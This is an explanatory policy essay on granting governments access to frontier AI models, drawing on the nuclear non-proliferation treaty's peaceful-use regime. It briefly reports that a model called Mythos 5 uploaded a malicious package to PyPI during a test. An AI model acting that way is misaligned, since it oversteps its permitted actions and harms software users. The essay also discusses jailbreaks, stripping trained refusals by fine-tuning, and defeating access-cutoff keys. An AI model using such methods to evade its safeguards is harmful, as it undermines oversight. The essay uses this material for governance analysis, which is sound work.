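# Judging whether a frontier AI model is safe to give to many governments

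## What it means to give a government a frontier model

In early June 2026 the American AI company Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Within days the EU lost that access because a US export-control order barred foreign nationals from the company's newest models. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not begin testing Mythos 5 until September.

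Reports disagree on what the EU lost. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes access as offered and then withdrawn. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists ENISA among the organisations that the order cut off, but also reports that Anthropic was still in talks with the agency days before. In *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, Pisonero Hernández quotes a source close to the talks saying that the two sides still had to agree on terms, and an ENISA source saying that nothing was confirmed. Most likely, the EU lost an offer and never had a working account. The European Commission did not confirm that ENISA was testing the model until 10 September, according to The New Indian Express's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic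 grants access* (2026).

Governments increasingly want the most capable AI models, and some of these governments are rivals. "Access" can mean anything from a promised login to a full copy of the model. For now, the developer usually judges whether a particular grant of access is safe, within whatever limits its home government sets.

### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly describes such models as those that "approach, reach or exceed the current state of the art". The label therefore applies to different models over time, and a government's access to any one model becomes outdated. A newer version of Mythos 5 already existed when ENISA received the model, and Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains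 access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that the agency did not get it.

Model weights are the learned numbers that encode a trained model's core intelligence (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Anyone who has the weights and knows the model's design can run the model without the developer. According to an analysis at the law and policy forum Just Security, a hostile holder can remove the model's restrictions, adapt it for harmful work, or study it to build a competitor.

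Under structured access, the developer keeps the weights. The user sends requests, usually to the developer's servers, and gets answers back. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a restricted programme of this kind, giving selected organisations access to Mythos so that they can find and fix flaws in their own systems. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about 200 organisations, including the US government, had the preview version. Structured access lets the developer shut off access, but it does not make the answers harmless, because a user who gets a working attack from the model can use it without the weights.

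Safeguards are the measures that stop or detect harmful use. They include refusals trained into the model, account monitoring, and classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that read requests or answers and block those they judge harmful. Two versions of one model can have different safeguards. Techzine, for example, describes Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the general public, as Mythos 5 with more restrictions. A decision to give a government a model is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which safeguards come with it. Safeguards are also imperfect. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats them across a wide range of tasks. Anthropic still expected that someone would eventually find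 one.

Uplift is how much better someone does at a task with the model than with the other resources they already have, which are the baseline. Anthropic used this comparison when it disputed the US order. It said it had reviewed the software flaws that a jailbroken Fable 5 had found, and that other public models could find them too, so the jailbreak gave an attacker no uplift. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the comparison is the right one to ask for, because a model's uplift matters more here than its overall capability.

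A state with many trained hackers has a higher baseline than one with a small computer-emergency team, but either may gain more from a given model, depending on the task. The Commission expects openly available models to keep closing the gap with the frontier, which would raise the baseline over time. A test score alone is weak evidence of uplift. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank, points out that what a model achieves in a real operation depends heavily on the operators' skill and the software built around the model.

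Dual-use describes things with both civilian and military or weapons uses. Mythos is a clear example. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, explains that the ability that lets a bank or a hospital find and repair its weaknesses would also let an attacker freeze payments or shut the hospital down. The model finds the weaknesses in both cases, and someone then decides whether to repair or exploit them.

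### Four roles for one recipient

RUSI sorts access by community, placing governments, independent evaluators and defenders of computer networks in separate groups. That is too coarse here, because a single government may want a model for several jobs. The four that matter most are testing the model, defending the government's own networks, doing ordinary office work, and conducting military or intelligence operations.

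A tester wants to learn what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, helped attack Fable's safeguards before release. A tester may need more access than any customer gets, perhaps including the model with its safeguards off, and the developer will want to know what happens to the findings. *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that leading laboratories have favoured UK AISI because it has no regulatory power. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model to evaluate it, fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and ask for the model's withdrawal from the market. A serious weakness that UK AISI would only report to the developer could therefore lead to a penalty if the Commission found it.

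A defender uses the model as a tool. Suppose a national cybersecurity agency runs Mythos over the software in the country's hospitals and receives a list of unrepaired flaws. Until someone repairs them, attackers could also use the list to break in, so it matters who sees it, how securely the agency stores it and how soon the software's makers hear about it. The Commission writes that AI is speeding up the discovery of flaws faster than their repair, which favours attackers for now.

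Press coverage of ENISA has confused these two roles. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* presents the agency's work as an early trial of the EU's power to examine models. But the Commission distinguishes between trying out a model for a defensive task and assessing the model's risks, and notes that the two need different skills and resources. Techzine reports that ENISA may use Mythos only for defensive purposes, so the agency looks more like a defender trying out a tool than a regulator inspecting a product.

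For ordinary administrative work, such as summarising case files or drafting letters, a ministry doesn't need a model that can break into computers, so a version with every safeguard in place is enough. Its concerns are confidentiality and continuity. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, so an American company would hold a month of a foreign ministry's official papers. When the US order arrived on 12 June, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 for all its customers, and a benefits office that relied on the model would have had to replace it immediately.

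When a developer gives a model to a military or intelligence agency, the purpose may be to harm someone. Chatham House cites reports that Anthropic engineers help the US National Security Agency (NSA) use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. A safeguard that stops the model from planning intrusions would make sense in a civilian ministry but would defeat the purpose here. The dispute is then over who sets the limits. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the use of the company's models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". In June a presidential directive told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that restrict how the government uses their technology. Later that month, DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, reported that parts of the agency had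 lost access to that newer model. A developer is unlikely to settle the terms of military use more easily with a foreign government than with its own.

The roles can overlap within one agency. The NSA both gathers foreign intelligence and protects American national-security systems, and such an agency can use what it learns in one job to do the other. A developer that approves a defensive use relies on the recipient to use the model only that way, or on its own ability to notice when the recipient does not.

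### Why several recipients are harder than one

A developer that gives a model to one government can ask whether the benefit to that state outweighs the risk. If the developer also gives it to a second state that distrusts the first, the benefit to one may be a risk to the other.

This problem is acute in software because rivals run so much of the same code. The Commission cites an industry report that 98% of codebases contain open-source components, which anyone may inspect and reuse. Two neighbouring states might run their power grids on the same program, and one might use Mythos to find a serious flaw in it. If that state tells the program's makers, both grids become safer, but if it keeps quiet, it has a way into its neighbour's grid. The neighbour cannot see which it has chosen and will probably plan for the worse case, even if the state was given Mythos for defence alone.

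Giving two rival states the same model may work well if both can repair their systems at the same speed, but many cannot. Equal access would then expose the slower state to a faster rival with the same tool, and the slower state could reasonably object, even though both were treated equally.

Each time one government gets access, others can cite it when they ask for their own. ENISA's access to Mythos would have been the first beyond the United States and Britain, according to The Next Web, and thirty members of the European Parliament had written to the Commission in May to demand it. After the June order, the British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance". OpenAI let ENISA test GPT-6 Astra within about a week of the model's September release. The EU can now cite that precedent to any developer that takes months to give access. At the G7 summit in June, governments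 discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", which Chatham House expects to deepen fears of a gap between countries with and without access.

Refusing access also carries risks. RUSI warns that states denied access will turn to models whose weights anyone can download, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. No developer can monitor a state that runs such a model on its own machines. Whether that outweighs the danger of granting access depends again on the baseline, meaning how far the open model lags behind the frontier model.

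The United States helps decide which governments get these models, since it reviews some of them before release and can stop their export, but it also uses them itself. An executive order of June 2026 asks developers to voluntarily give the US government early access to their most capable models, before any other partner. A foreign government that the United States turns down may suspect that the decision was made for US advantage rather than safety, and it could not check this from the public record.

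### Three senses of "safe"

A grant can go wrong in three ways, and a precaution against one may do nothing for the others.

A government may misuse the model it is given. States have already misused commercially available models, which they can get without special access. By Anthropic's account, which RUSI cites, a Chinese state-sponsored group used one such model and its own software to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets in late 2025. A vetted government account might even be easier to monitor than an anonymous one, if the government agrees to be monitored.

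The model or its outputs may also leak to others. A thief who steals the weights has the whole model permanently. Structured access reduces the losses, but officials can still share a login, intruders can take over an account, and anyone with the answers can pass them on. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud* reports that the US Commerce Department justified its June order by the risk that the models might reach military or intelligence users in countries of concern. A close ally with weak computer security could pose this risk even if it had no wish to misuse the model.

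The model itself may also misbehave, even when its user means no harm. In September Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software, during a test in which it was mistakenly left connected to the internet. An agency that lets such a model act on live government networks takes on the same kind of risk, even if its security is good.

Precautions can also conflict. Anthropic monitors use and stores customer data to catch jailbreaks, which helps prevent misuse. But an intelligence service would see that stored data as a record of its secrets on somebody else's servers. If the developer agrees not to monitor the service or store its data, it loses its best means of noticing abuse.

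### How much of the decision has published rules

Published practice covers parts of this. The EU's AI Act sets out when the European Commission may demand a model for evaluation. The Commission has also promised a "Blueprint" for structured access to models with advanced cyber capabilities, due by the end of 2026. It is meant to include criteria for different kinds of European organisation, security conditions, and plans for what to do if a developer or a foreign government withdraws access. The Blueprint will be guidance and will not place new obligations on developers. The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems* notes that the action plan behind it has no legal force either. Because the Blueprint covers only cybersecurity and European recipients, it would not tell a developer how to weigh the claims of two rival states. As of early December 2026, it does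 not appear to have been published.

American practice is less clear. The Trump administration reportedly finished a framework for frontier models in early August and declined to release it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said in mid-October that it was still unknown whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments at all.

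RUSI names several forums that could work out common standards, but says none is yet responsible for the question of government access. No official body appears to have published a complete procedure covering a government's request, testing, licensing and checks on what the recipient does afterwards. Developers and officials have been deciding case by case, using rules borrowed from arms control, export licensing and computer security.

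## What claim governments have to the technology: the nuclear treaty's right to peaceful use

A government that asks for a frontier model may argue that it has a right to one. The closest precedent is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties. The treaty recognises a right to civilian nuclear technology, even though much of that technology can also help a state build a bomb. Governments have argued for more than fifty years over what the right covers, and the states that sell nuclear technology have attached many conditions. Several proposals for sharing AI copy parts of this system.

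### The text of Article IV

The NPT treats five states as nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. These five promise to pursue disarmament negotiations, and all other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. *A Broken Bargain?*, a paper from the British security think tank BASIC, describes the treaty as a bargain that links disarmament to the right to peaceful use under inspection.

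Under the first paragraph of Article IV, nothing in the treaty affects "the inalienable right of all the Parties" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination and in conformity with Articles I and ...". Article I forbids the five nuclear-weapon states from handing over nuclear weapons or helping other states make them. Article II forbids all other parties from receiving or making them. A state therefore cannot invoke Article IV to defend a weapons programme.

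Goodman (2026) argues in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* that the NPT recognises this right but does not create it. Goodman, who spent thirty years on nuclear policy at the US State Department, treats the right as part of a state's ordinary sovereignty over its resources. On that view, states already had the right to build reactors before the NPT existed, and joining the treaty did not enlarge that right.

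In the second paragraph, all parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses, and have a right to take part in it. Parties that are able to must also help develop peaceful applications, especially in states without nuclear weapons, and must consider the needs of developing regions. The obligation is real but loose, because a state can facilitate exchange in general and still refuse to sell a particular reactor to a particular buyer.

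Article III requires each party without nuclear weapons to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that it is not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Nuclear lawyers call these checks "safeguards", a term unrelated to the safeguards on an AI model. A state must accept the checks to enjoy the right to peaceful use, but Article III also requires the IAEA to avoid "hampering the economic or technological development of the Parties". In Goodman's reading, a state that runs a secret programme loses the protection of Article IV, even if it says the programme is peaceful.

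### Whether the right covers enrichment

The longest dispute is about enrichment, which the NPT does not mention. Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to a few per cent for most power stations and to about 90% for weapons, and the same kind of plant can do both. The treaty also does not mention reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel and raises a similar problem.

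Some states want explicit recognition of a right to every stage of fuel production. A few go further and argue that other states must respect whatever they decide to build. Iran, for example, claims that sanctions and attacks on its nuclear facilities violate its rights under the treaty.

Goodman argues that the NPT generally permits enrichment under IAEA inspection but guarantees nobody the technology. The negotiating history supports both points. The United States told other negotiators, and later its own Senate, that the treaty did not prohibit enrichment if the plant and its product were under inspection. Several countries proposed amendments to spell out a right to fuel technology and a duty to supply fuel, but the negotiators did not adopt them. The United States also made clear that the treaty's duty to facilitate exchange would not override export controls or intellectual property.

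Britain reads the treaty more strictly. In a United Nations transcript of a meeting on the NPT, its delegation argues that the treaty confers no "standalone right" to enrichment or reprocessing. The delegation says Article IV is not an automatic entitlement to sensitive technology, because it depends on conformity with Articles I and II.

These two readings are closer than they sound, because a state may be free to do something without having a claim to others' help. Goodman's evidence shows that an NPT party may enrich uranium under inspection without breaking the treaty, and the British statement mainly denies that anyone must supply the means. The harder disagreement is over who decides when a programme no longer deserves trust. In 2003 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had done undeclared nuclear work, and two years later the agency's board found Iran in non-compliance. The UN Security Council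 then imposed sanctions. The board and the Council are both made up of governments, some of them Iran's rivals, so a state in Iran's position can always say that its opponents judged the case.

Developing countries also complain that export controls infringe their rights under the second paragraph. Goodman finds little evidence for this. The IAEA's yearly spending on technical assistance rose from $2.5 million in 1968 to $156 million in 2024, about 50% more than growth in prices, population and membership can explain. Over the same period, the number of countries with nuclear power rose from six to more than thirty. These figures are good evidence that cooperation has grown but weaker evidence about the complaint, because a country can receive plenty of help with cancer treatment and still be unable to buy the fuel technology it wants.

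### What the 2026 Review Conference did with the dispute

The parties review the treaty about every five years. Their 2026 conference, held in New York from late April to 22 May, was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. Peaceful use was one of the easier subjects at first. Most states welcomed the first draft's support for wider access to civilian nuclear energy, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two*.

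The conference broke down over Iran. The last draft contained a sentence that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) cites diplomats who said that the American delegation insisted on naming Iran and that Iran refused. Iran also objected because the drafters had removed earlier language about the US and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear facilities. The conference president saw no consensus and never put the draft forward. In the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the American representative accuses Iran of holding the other parties hostage, and Iran's representative accuses the nuclear powers of breaking their promise to disarm.

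The blog post *International Safeguards at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026) compares the successive drafts. In the last draft, the paragraph on the IAEA calls for inspection "consistent with" Article IV but doesn't elaborate. This fits Goodman's prediction in March that only text that quotes or refers to the treaty without elaboration could win consensus. The parties adopted none of the drafts, so that wording has no standing and the dispute over enrichment is unchanged. In November, Khotcholava's *The fault lines that persist six months on* (2026) still listed peaceful use among the areas of division.

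The attacks on Iran also raise doubt about the right to peaceful use. Iran had accepted inspection, and two nuclear-armed states bombed its facilities anyway. They could point to Iran's long record of incomplete cooperation, and an inspected state with a clean record might fare better. But Sanaa Alvira, in Pugwash's *The NPT at a Crossroads* (2026), argues that suppliers lose credibility when their own actions undermine the right they claim to uphold. A government considering a foreign AI model, under conditions set by the supplier's home state, could doubt the supplier's credibility for the same reason.

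### How suppliers made the right conditional

In practice, what a state can obtain depends on three sets of conditions. The first is inspection by the IAEA. Under the standard agreement, a state declares all its nuclear material, and inspectors check the declaration with measurements, seals and cameras. This works well for declared sites but poorly for hidden ones. After inspectors discovered Iraq's secret programme in 1991, the IAEA drew up an "additional protocol" that gives it more information and wider access, but states may decline to sign it. The first draft at the 2026 conference called the two agreements together "the enhanced verification standard" for states that have both, but the drafters later dropped the phrase. A supplier that wants the stronger checks everywhere must therefore demand them itself.

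The second source of conditions is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal club through which exporting states coordinate such demands. Its guidelines go beyond the NPT. A buyer without recognised nuclear-weapon status must normally accept IAEA inspection of all its nuclear activities, including those unrelated to the purchase. It must also protect the material physically, ask before passing sensitive items on, and promise not to make nuclear explosives. The guidelines also cover dual-use equipment, which exporting governments license case by case, and call for special restraint over enrichment and reprocessing. Each member applies the guidelines, which are not a treaty, through its own law.

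American law generally requires the United States to have an agreement with another government before major nuclear exports to that country. The partner must accept inspection and needs American consent before it enriches or reprocesses material from the United States. If it tests a nuclear device, the United States can demand the material and equipment back. In its 2009 agreement, the United Arab Emirates went further and promised not to enrich or reprocess at all. The NPT had left that option open, and the UAE gave it up in return for American cooperation.

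Other states have refused that kind of exchange. Goodman recounts that some states suspected an attempt to take away their rights when President George W. Bush proposed in 2004 to guarantee reactor fuel to countries that renounced enrichment and reprocessing. A supplier may see a condition as a term of cooperation, while the buyer believes it already has a right to what is being offered.

### India's CIRUS reactor and the 1974 test

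Many of these conditions exist because an earlier set failed. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor near Bombay, later called CIRUS, and the United States provided the heavy water it needed to run. India promised Canada that it would use the reactor and its products only for peaceful purposes, and made a similar promise to the United States about the heavy water. The reactor started up in 1960.

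Neither agreement provided for international inspection. The IAEA did not exist until 1957, and its inspection system was still rudimentary when the reactor opened. Meanwhile, India built its own plant to separate plutonium from used fuel. On 18 May 1974, it exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from CIRUS.

India said that it had kept its promise, because the test was a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The claim was less strange then than it sounds now, since both the United States and the Soviet Union had experimented with nuclear explosions for digging and mining. The NPT itself, which India never joined, has an article on sharing the benefits of such explosions. Canada rejected the argument, having warned India in 1971 that using Canadian-supplied material in an explosive device would put their cooperation at risk. It suspended nuclear cooperation within days of the test and ended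 it in 1976, but India kept the reactor and ran it until 2010.

The agreements left "peaceful" undefined, so India could adopt a meaning the suppliers did not share. They also gave the suppliers no practical way to see what was happening or recover what they had sold. A promise to use an AI model for "defensive purposes" could fail in the same way if a cyber agency kept the flaws it found to itself and called the work defensive research. The supplier would do better to specify what the agency must do with each flaw and how anyone will check. The supplier could also cut off a hosted model much more easily than it could get back a reactor, although a government that holds the weights is in roughly the position India was in after 1974.

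Supplier states founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response to India's 1974 nuclear test and published guidelines in 1977. In 2008 the group exempted India from the rule that a buyer must accept inspection of all its nuclear activities. India had nuclear weapons and was still outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the United States wanted closer ties with it and pressed for the exemption. States that had joined the treaty and given up weapons could fairly question what they had gained by it.

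### What inspectors can count

Nuclear inspection is easier because a bomb needs a certain amount of material. The IAEA plans its work around the "significant quantity", the approximate amount at which it cannot rule out that a state could make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The figures allow for some loss during manufacture. Some experts think they are too high.

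With such a number, inspectors can compare a plant's records with their own measurements and judge whether a significant quantity could be missing. They also set deadlines so that they would detect a diversion before the state could turn the material into a weapon. CIRUS could produce roughly one significant quantity of plutonium in a year of full operation, so inspectors with access to its fuel would have had a definite amount to look for.

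No comparable figure exists for the use of an AI model. A thousand requests might come from a hospital checking its software or an intelligence service preparing an attack, and a single answer could matter more than all the rest. Another difficulty is that copying model weights leaves the original file unchanged, whereas removing plutonium from a store reduces the amount there.

Computing power is the closest substitute. Regulators in several countries give extra scrutiny to models trained with more than a set number of calculations, often 10<sup>26</sup>. This threshold helps them choose which models to examine, but they can't use it to tell what a government does with a model afterwards, because it measures only the computation used in training.

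### No treaty gives states a right to AI

No treaty now gives states a right to AI comparable to the one in Article IV. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not entitle any state to receive a model. UN General Assembly resolutions have called for helping developing countries with AI, but they are not binding. Human rights law recognises a right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress, but that right belongs to individuals and is too general to settle whether a company must open an account for a foreign government.

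Other dual-use treaties have language much like Article IV. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, also promises the "fullest possible exchange" of biological equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. A government might argue that this promise covers an AI model for vaccine research. Even if other governments accepted the argument, experience with Article IV suggests that they would keep their export controls and their freedom to refuse a particular sale.

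Governments still have ways to press for access. The European Union can demand a model for evaluation because it controls its own market, but a small country with few customers has much less of this power. Market power also helps a government more when it asks to test a model than when it asks to use one. Governments without that power must rely on a contract, an alliance or an argument that sharing would be good policy.

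### Proposals for sharing AI's benefits

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines that last argument and gives three main reasons for sharing. The first is economic growth in poorer countries, which might otherwise get AI's benefits late or hardly at all. The second is self-determination, because countries that depend on foreign systems have little say in how those systems develop. The third is foreign policy, since a leading state can use AI to strengthen alliances, open markets or win support for the rules it prefers.

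They also distinguish three things that a state or company could share:

- the resources for building AI, such as computing power, data and skilled people
- access to finished systems, through applications, a programming interface or openly released models
- money, for example a portion of company profits or tax revenue

The choice of what to share depends on the reason for sharing. A country that wants self-determination gains little from a login that a foreign company controls, but may gain a lot from computing power and training. A health ministry that wants better diagnosis may be happy with the login. Money is the safest thing for the supplier to give because it conveys no dangerous capability, but it doesn't directly help a country use or shape AI.

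Dennis and colleagues list five problems with sharing AI. It may be unnecessary if markets spread AI anyway, or unworkable because the parties want different things. It may put dangerous capabilities in more hands, leading states may block it for strategic reasons, and powerful states may use it for coercion. Dennis and colleagues point out that such coercion looks bad to a recipient who wants independence but may look good to a supplier who wants influence.

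The strategic case for sharing relies on that influence. Suppose the United States offers an ally monitored access to a model that is not on public sale and that the ally could not build itself. In return, the ally protects its own AI systems better and helps enforce export controls on chips, steps that the United States could not easily compel.

But the American side could still cut the ally off, and a government will concede little for access that may disappear as quickly as it did in June 2026. The offer also gets harder to design as the supplier asks for more. An ally might accept a safety standard in exchange for a useful research tool. A rival that is asked to stop developing its own frontier models would probably want something that made it much more powerful, which the supplier would have the most reason to refuse.

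### An agency that would control chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a permanent system in place of separate bargains. Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who posted the paper in July 2025, wants an International AI Agency with the same two tasks as the IAEA. The agency would promote access to AI for peaceful purposes and check that states and companies develop frontier models safely. It would start by getting national testing bodies to agree on common standards, then monitor whether companies follow them, and might eventually inspect data centres.

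A "Secure Chips Agreement" would enforce the standards. Participating states would refuse to export large numbers of the most advanced AI chips to any country that did not meet the standards. The country could buy again once it complied. The rule copies Article III of the NPT, which bars exports of nuclear material and equipment unless the IAEA can inspect them.

Belfield argues that chips suit this role because few companies can make them. Many steps in the supply chain have one to three suppliers, while each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Chips also go out of date quickly, so a state could not stockpile them and then ignore the rules. The controls could be narrow, since the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips.

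Belfield acknowledges that states would have more reason to smuggle chips or develop their own, and that countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent a system that lets only some countries have a technology, which is an old complaint about the NPT. Belfield also expects the agency to begin with American allies and without China. That might be the only practical way to start, but it would leave out China, the rival whose access is hardest to judge.

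The proposal also governs only who can assemble enough chips to train or run frontier systems on a large scale, so it would settle less about models than its name suggests. A state with no advanced chips could still use Mythos through Anthropic's servers, and a state that met every standard could buy chips but be refused an account by Anthropic. Although the scheme borrows from the NPT, it contains no clear equivalent of Article IV's right to take part in exchange.

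### Whether the nuclear model fits

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) rejects the comparison altogether. It argues that the technologies differ in three ways. AI has far more uses than nuclear energy, so restricting it does more harm. AI has no ingredient that suppliers can withhold as they withhold plutonium and enriched uranium. And its military value rises gradually with performance, whereas even one crude nuclear weapon changes a state's position.

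The second point weakens Belfield's plan the most. Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something nobody else can get. They cite reports of large-scale chip smuggling into China and expect Chinese manufacturers to eventually catch up. Better algorithms can also reduce the number of chips needed for a given result. If openly available models are good enough for most military and criminal uses, controlling the best chips will not prevent those uses.

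Belfield had answered an earlier version of this objection. A trained model is intangible, but training one takes huge data centres and a lot of electricity, which governments can find and monitor. Belfield also judged in 2024 that smuggling was small in scale and that self-sufficiency in chips was at least years away. The two sides disagree partly about facts that change from year to year, and Belfield concedes that the plan would be much less compelling if progress stopped depending on ever more computing power.

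Another reply is that a finished frontier model is, in one narrow sense, easier to withhold than uranium, because a developer that keeps the weights secure can exclude anyone from a hosted model by closing an account. The exclusion lasts only until a competitor offers something as good, perhaps a few months. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls can gain time, and say the real question is how to use it. A few months could be enough to repair the most serious security flaws in a country's hospitals and power stations before attackers have the same tool.

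Their point about general usefulness is a stronger argument against restricting AI as a whole than against limiting a model with unusual hacking ability, because a ministry that needs help with letters can use a safer version. They also write that AI is "not a weapon at all". That is true of the technology in general, but a rival's intelligence service can still use a model to break into a state's networks.

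AI adds to a government's power gradually, so granting access will rarely transform that power overnight, and refusing will rarely keep the government harmless. A supplier therefore has to estimate how much a model would strengthen a particular state and for how long. Nuclear suppliers could ask the simpler question of whether a sale would bring the buyer closer to its first bomb.

Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common safety standards for a technology that almost every country uses. Such standards could help governments trust one another's tests of AI models. They would help less in deciding who gets a model first, because aviation standards mostly cover how countries operate aircraft and leave governments to decide who may buy a fighter jet.

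## Choosing the form of access and whether it can be withdrawn

A developer that agrees to a government's request must still choose the form of access. It can offer an account on its own servers, with every safeguard in place or with some relaxed. It can also install the model in the government's data centre or hand over the weights. Each successive option lets the government do more with the model and lets the developer see less of how it is used. Once the government has the weights, nobody can reliably withdraw its access.

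### An account on the developer's servers

Officials with a fully safeguarded account can question the model and give it documents and long tasks, but they can't inspect or alter it. On Fable 5, classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic reports that this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions, so a ministry that mainly drafts letters would rarely be affected.

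The developer can see nearly all traffic. Anthropic stores Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, including requests that arrive through another company's cloud service, which helps it spot attacks that only become visible across many requests. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic introduced an alternative that combines automated misuse monitoring with no data retention. Governments may find this alternative easier to accept, but investigators who discovered a new kind of attack would presumably have no old conversations to search.

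The developer can also end this access at any moment, as Anthropic did in June 2026, and restore it later. But closing an account does not recover answers the government has already saved, and it leaves any forgotten second login active. Whether remote use legally counts as an export is a separate question.

### One model under two sets of safeguards

Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic launched the two together on 9 June but limited Mythos to the network defenders and infrastructure providers in Project Glasswing. It also planned to give a small number of biology researchers a version with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted but the cybersecurity ones still in place. A government that wants to search hospital software for flaws could therefore get help with hacking without getting extra help with biology.

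A government with access to Mythos can find serious flaws and develop working attacks on them. Anthropic retains the traffic as it does for Fable, but it is harder to interpret because a defender testing a hospital's network sends much the same requests as an intruder. Anthropic can close the account or, less drastically, restore the safeguards and leave the government with Fable.

Anthropic's two published criteria for relaxing safeguards are a partner's "overall trustworthiness" and the benefit of what the partner wants to do. They come from October 2024 notes that Anthropic (2026) still displays on its policy page and labels as non-binding plans. The company intended vetting partners in this way to make up for the protection lost when it relaxes safeguards, for example for safety testing.

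The criteria are sensible but incomplete. The notes do not explain how to weigh one against the other when a distrusted government has an obviously useful purpose, such as repairing its power grid. They also do not explain how to judge the trustworthiness of a state, whose hospital regulator and spy agency may answer to the same prime minister. Because Anthropic applies the criteria to one partner at a time, they do not account for how a rival might react. The published criteria also omit the US government's judgement of the recipient, which matters because Anthropic consults that government when widening access to Mythos 5.

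### A model in the government's own data centre

Some governments will not send secrets to a foreign company's servers, and some classified networks have no connection to the internet. In these cases, the developer can install the model on machines at the government's own sites. OpenAI agreed in 2025 to do this for the US national laboratories, on a supercomputer at Los Alamos. The recipient can use the model on its most sensitive files and keep using it even if a foreign government orders the developer to stop supplying it.

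If the machines running the model are connected to the developer, they can send it usage figures and classifier alerts. If the government cuts them off from outside networks, the developer learns only what the government chooses to pass on, or what the developer's staff notice if the government lets them in.

Ending access also comes to depend on technical controls that the recipient may try to defeat. The developer can design the software to stop working unless it receives a new digital key every month, and can then refuse to send one. This works until the recipient finds a way to run the software without the key. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) recommends protecting weights from outside testers with trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor that even the computer's operator should be unable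 to read. It would be much harder to protect them from a state that has the machines in its own building and engineers with years to work on them.

Under this arrangement, the developer gives up much of its control so that the government can count on continued access, so a government that fears a repeat of June 2026 will ask for it.

### Possession of the weights

A government with the weights can run as many copies as its computers allow, retrain the model for its own purposes and pass it to an ally. The developer sees none of this. A contract can require the government to delete the files at the end of a term, but the developer cannot reliably confirm that no copy survives.

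A government that received the weights of Fable 5 would not get its classifiers, so it would also have Mythos 5. Nachez explains in *Same model, different safeguards* that Anthropic applies the classifiers when the model runs and keeps them separate from the weights. The government would still get the refusals that Anthropic trained into the model, but Hurel and colleagues cite research that undid such training in Llama 2, an open model from Meta, by training it further.

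Even a careful recipient can lose control of the files. In 2023 Meta gave an earlier model, LLaMA, to approved outside researchers. The full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, and Meta had no way to recall it.

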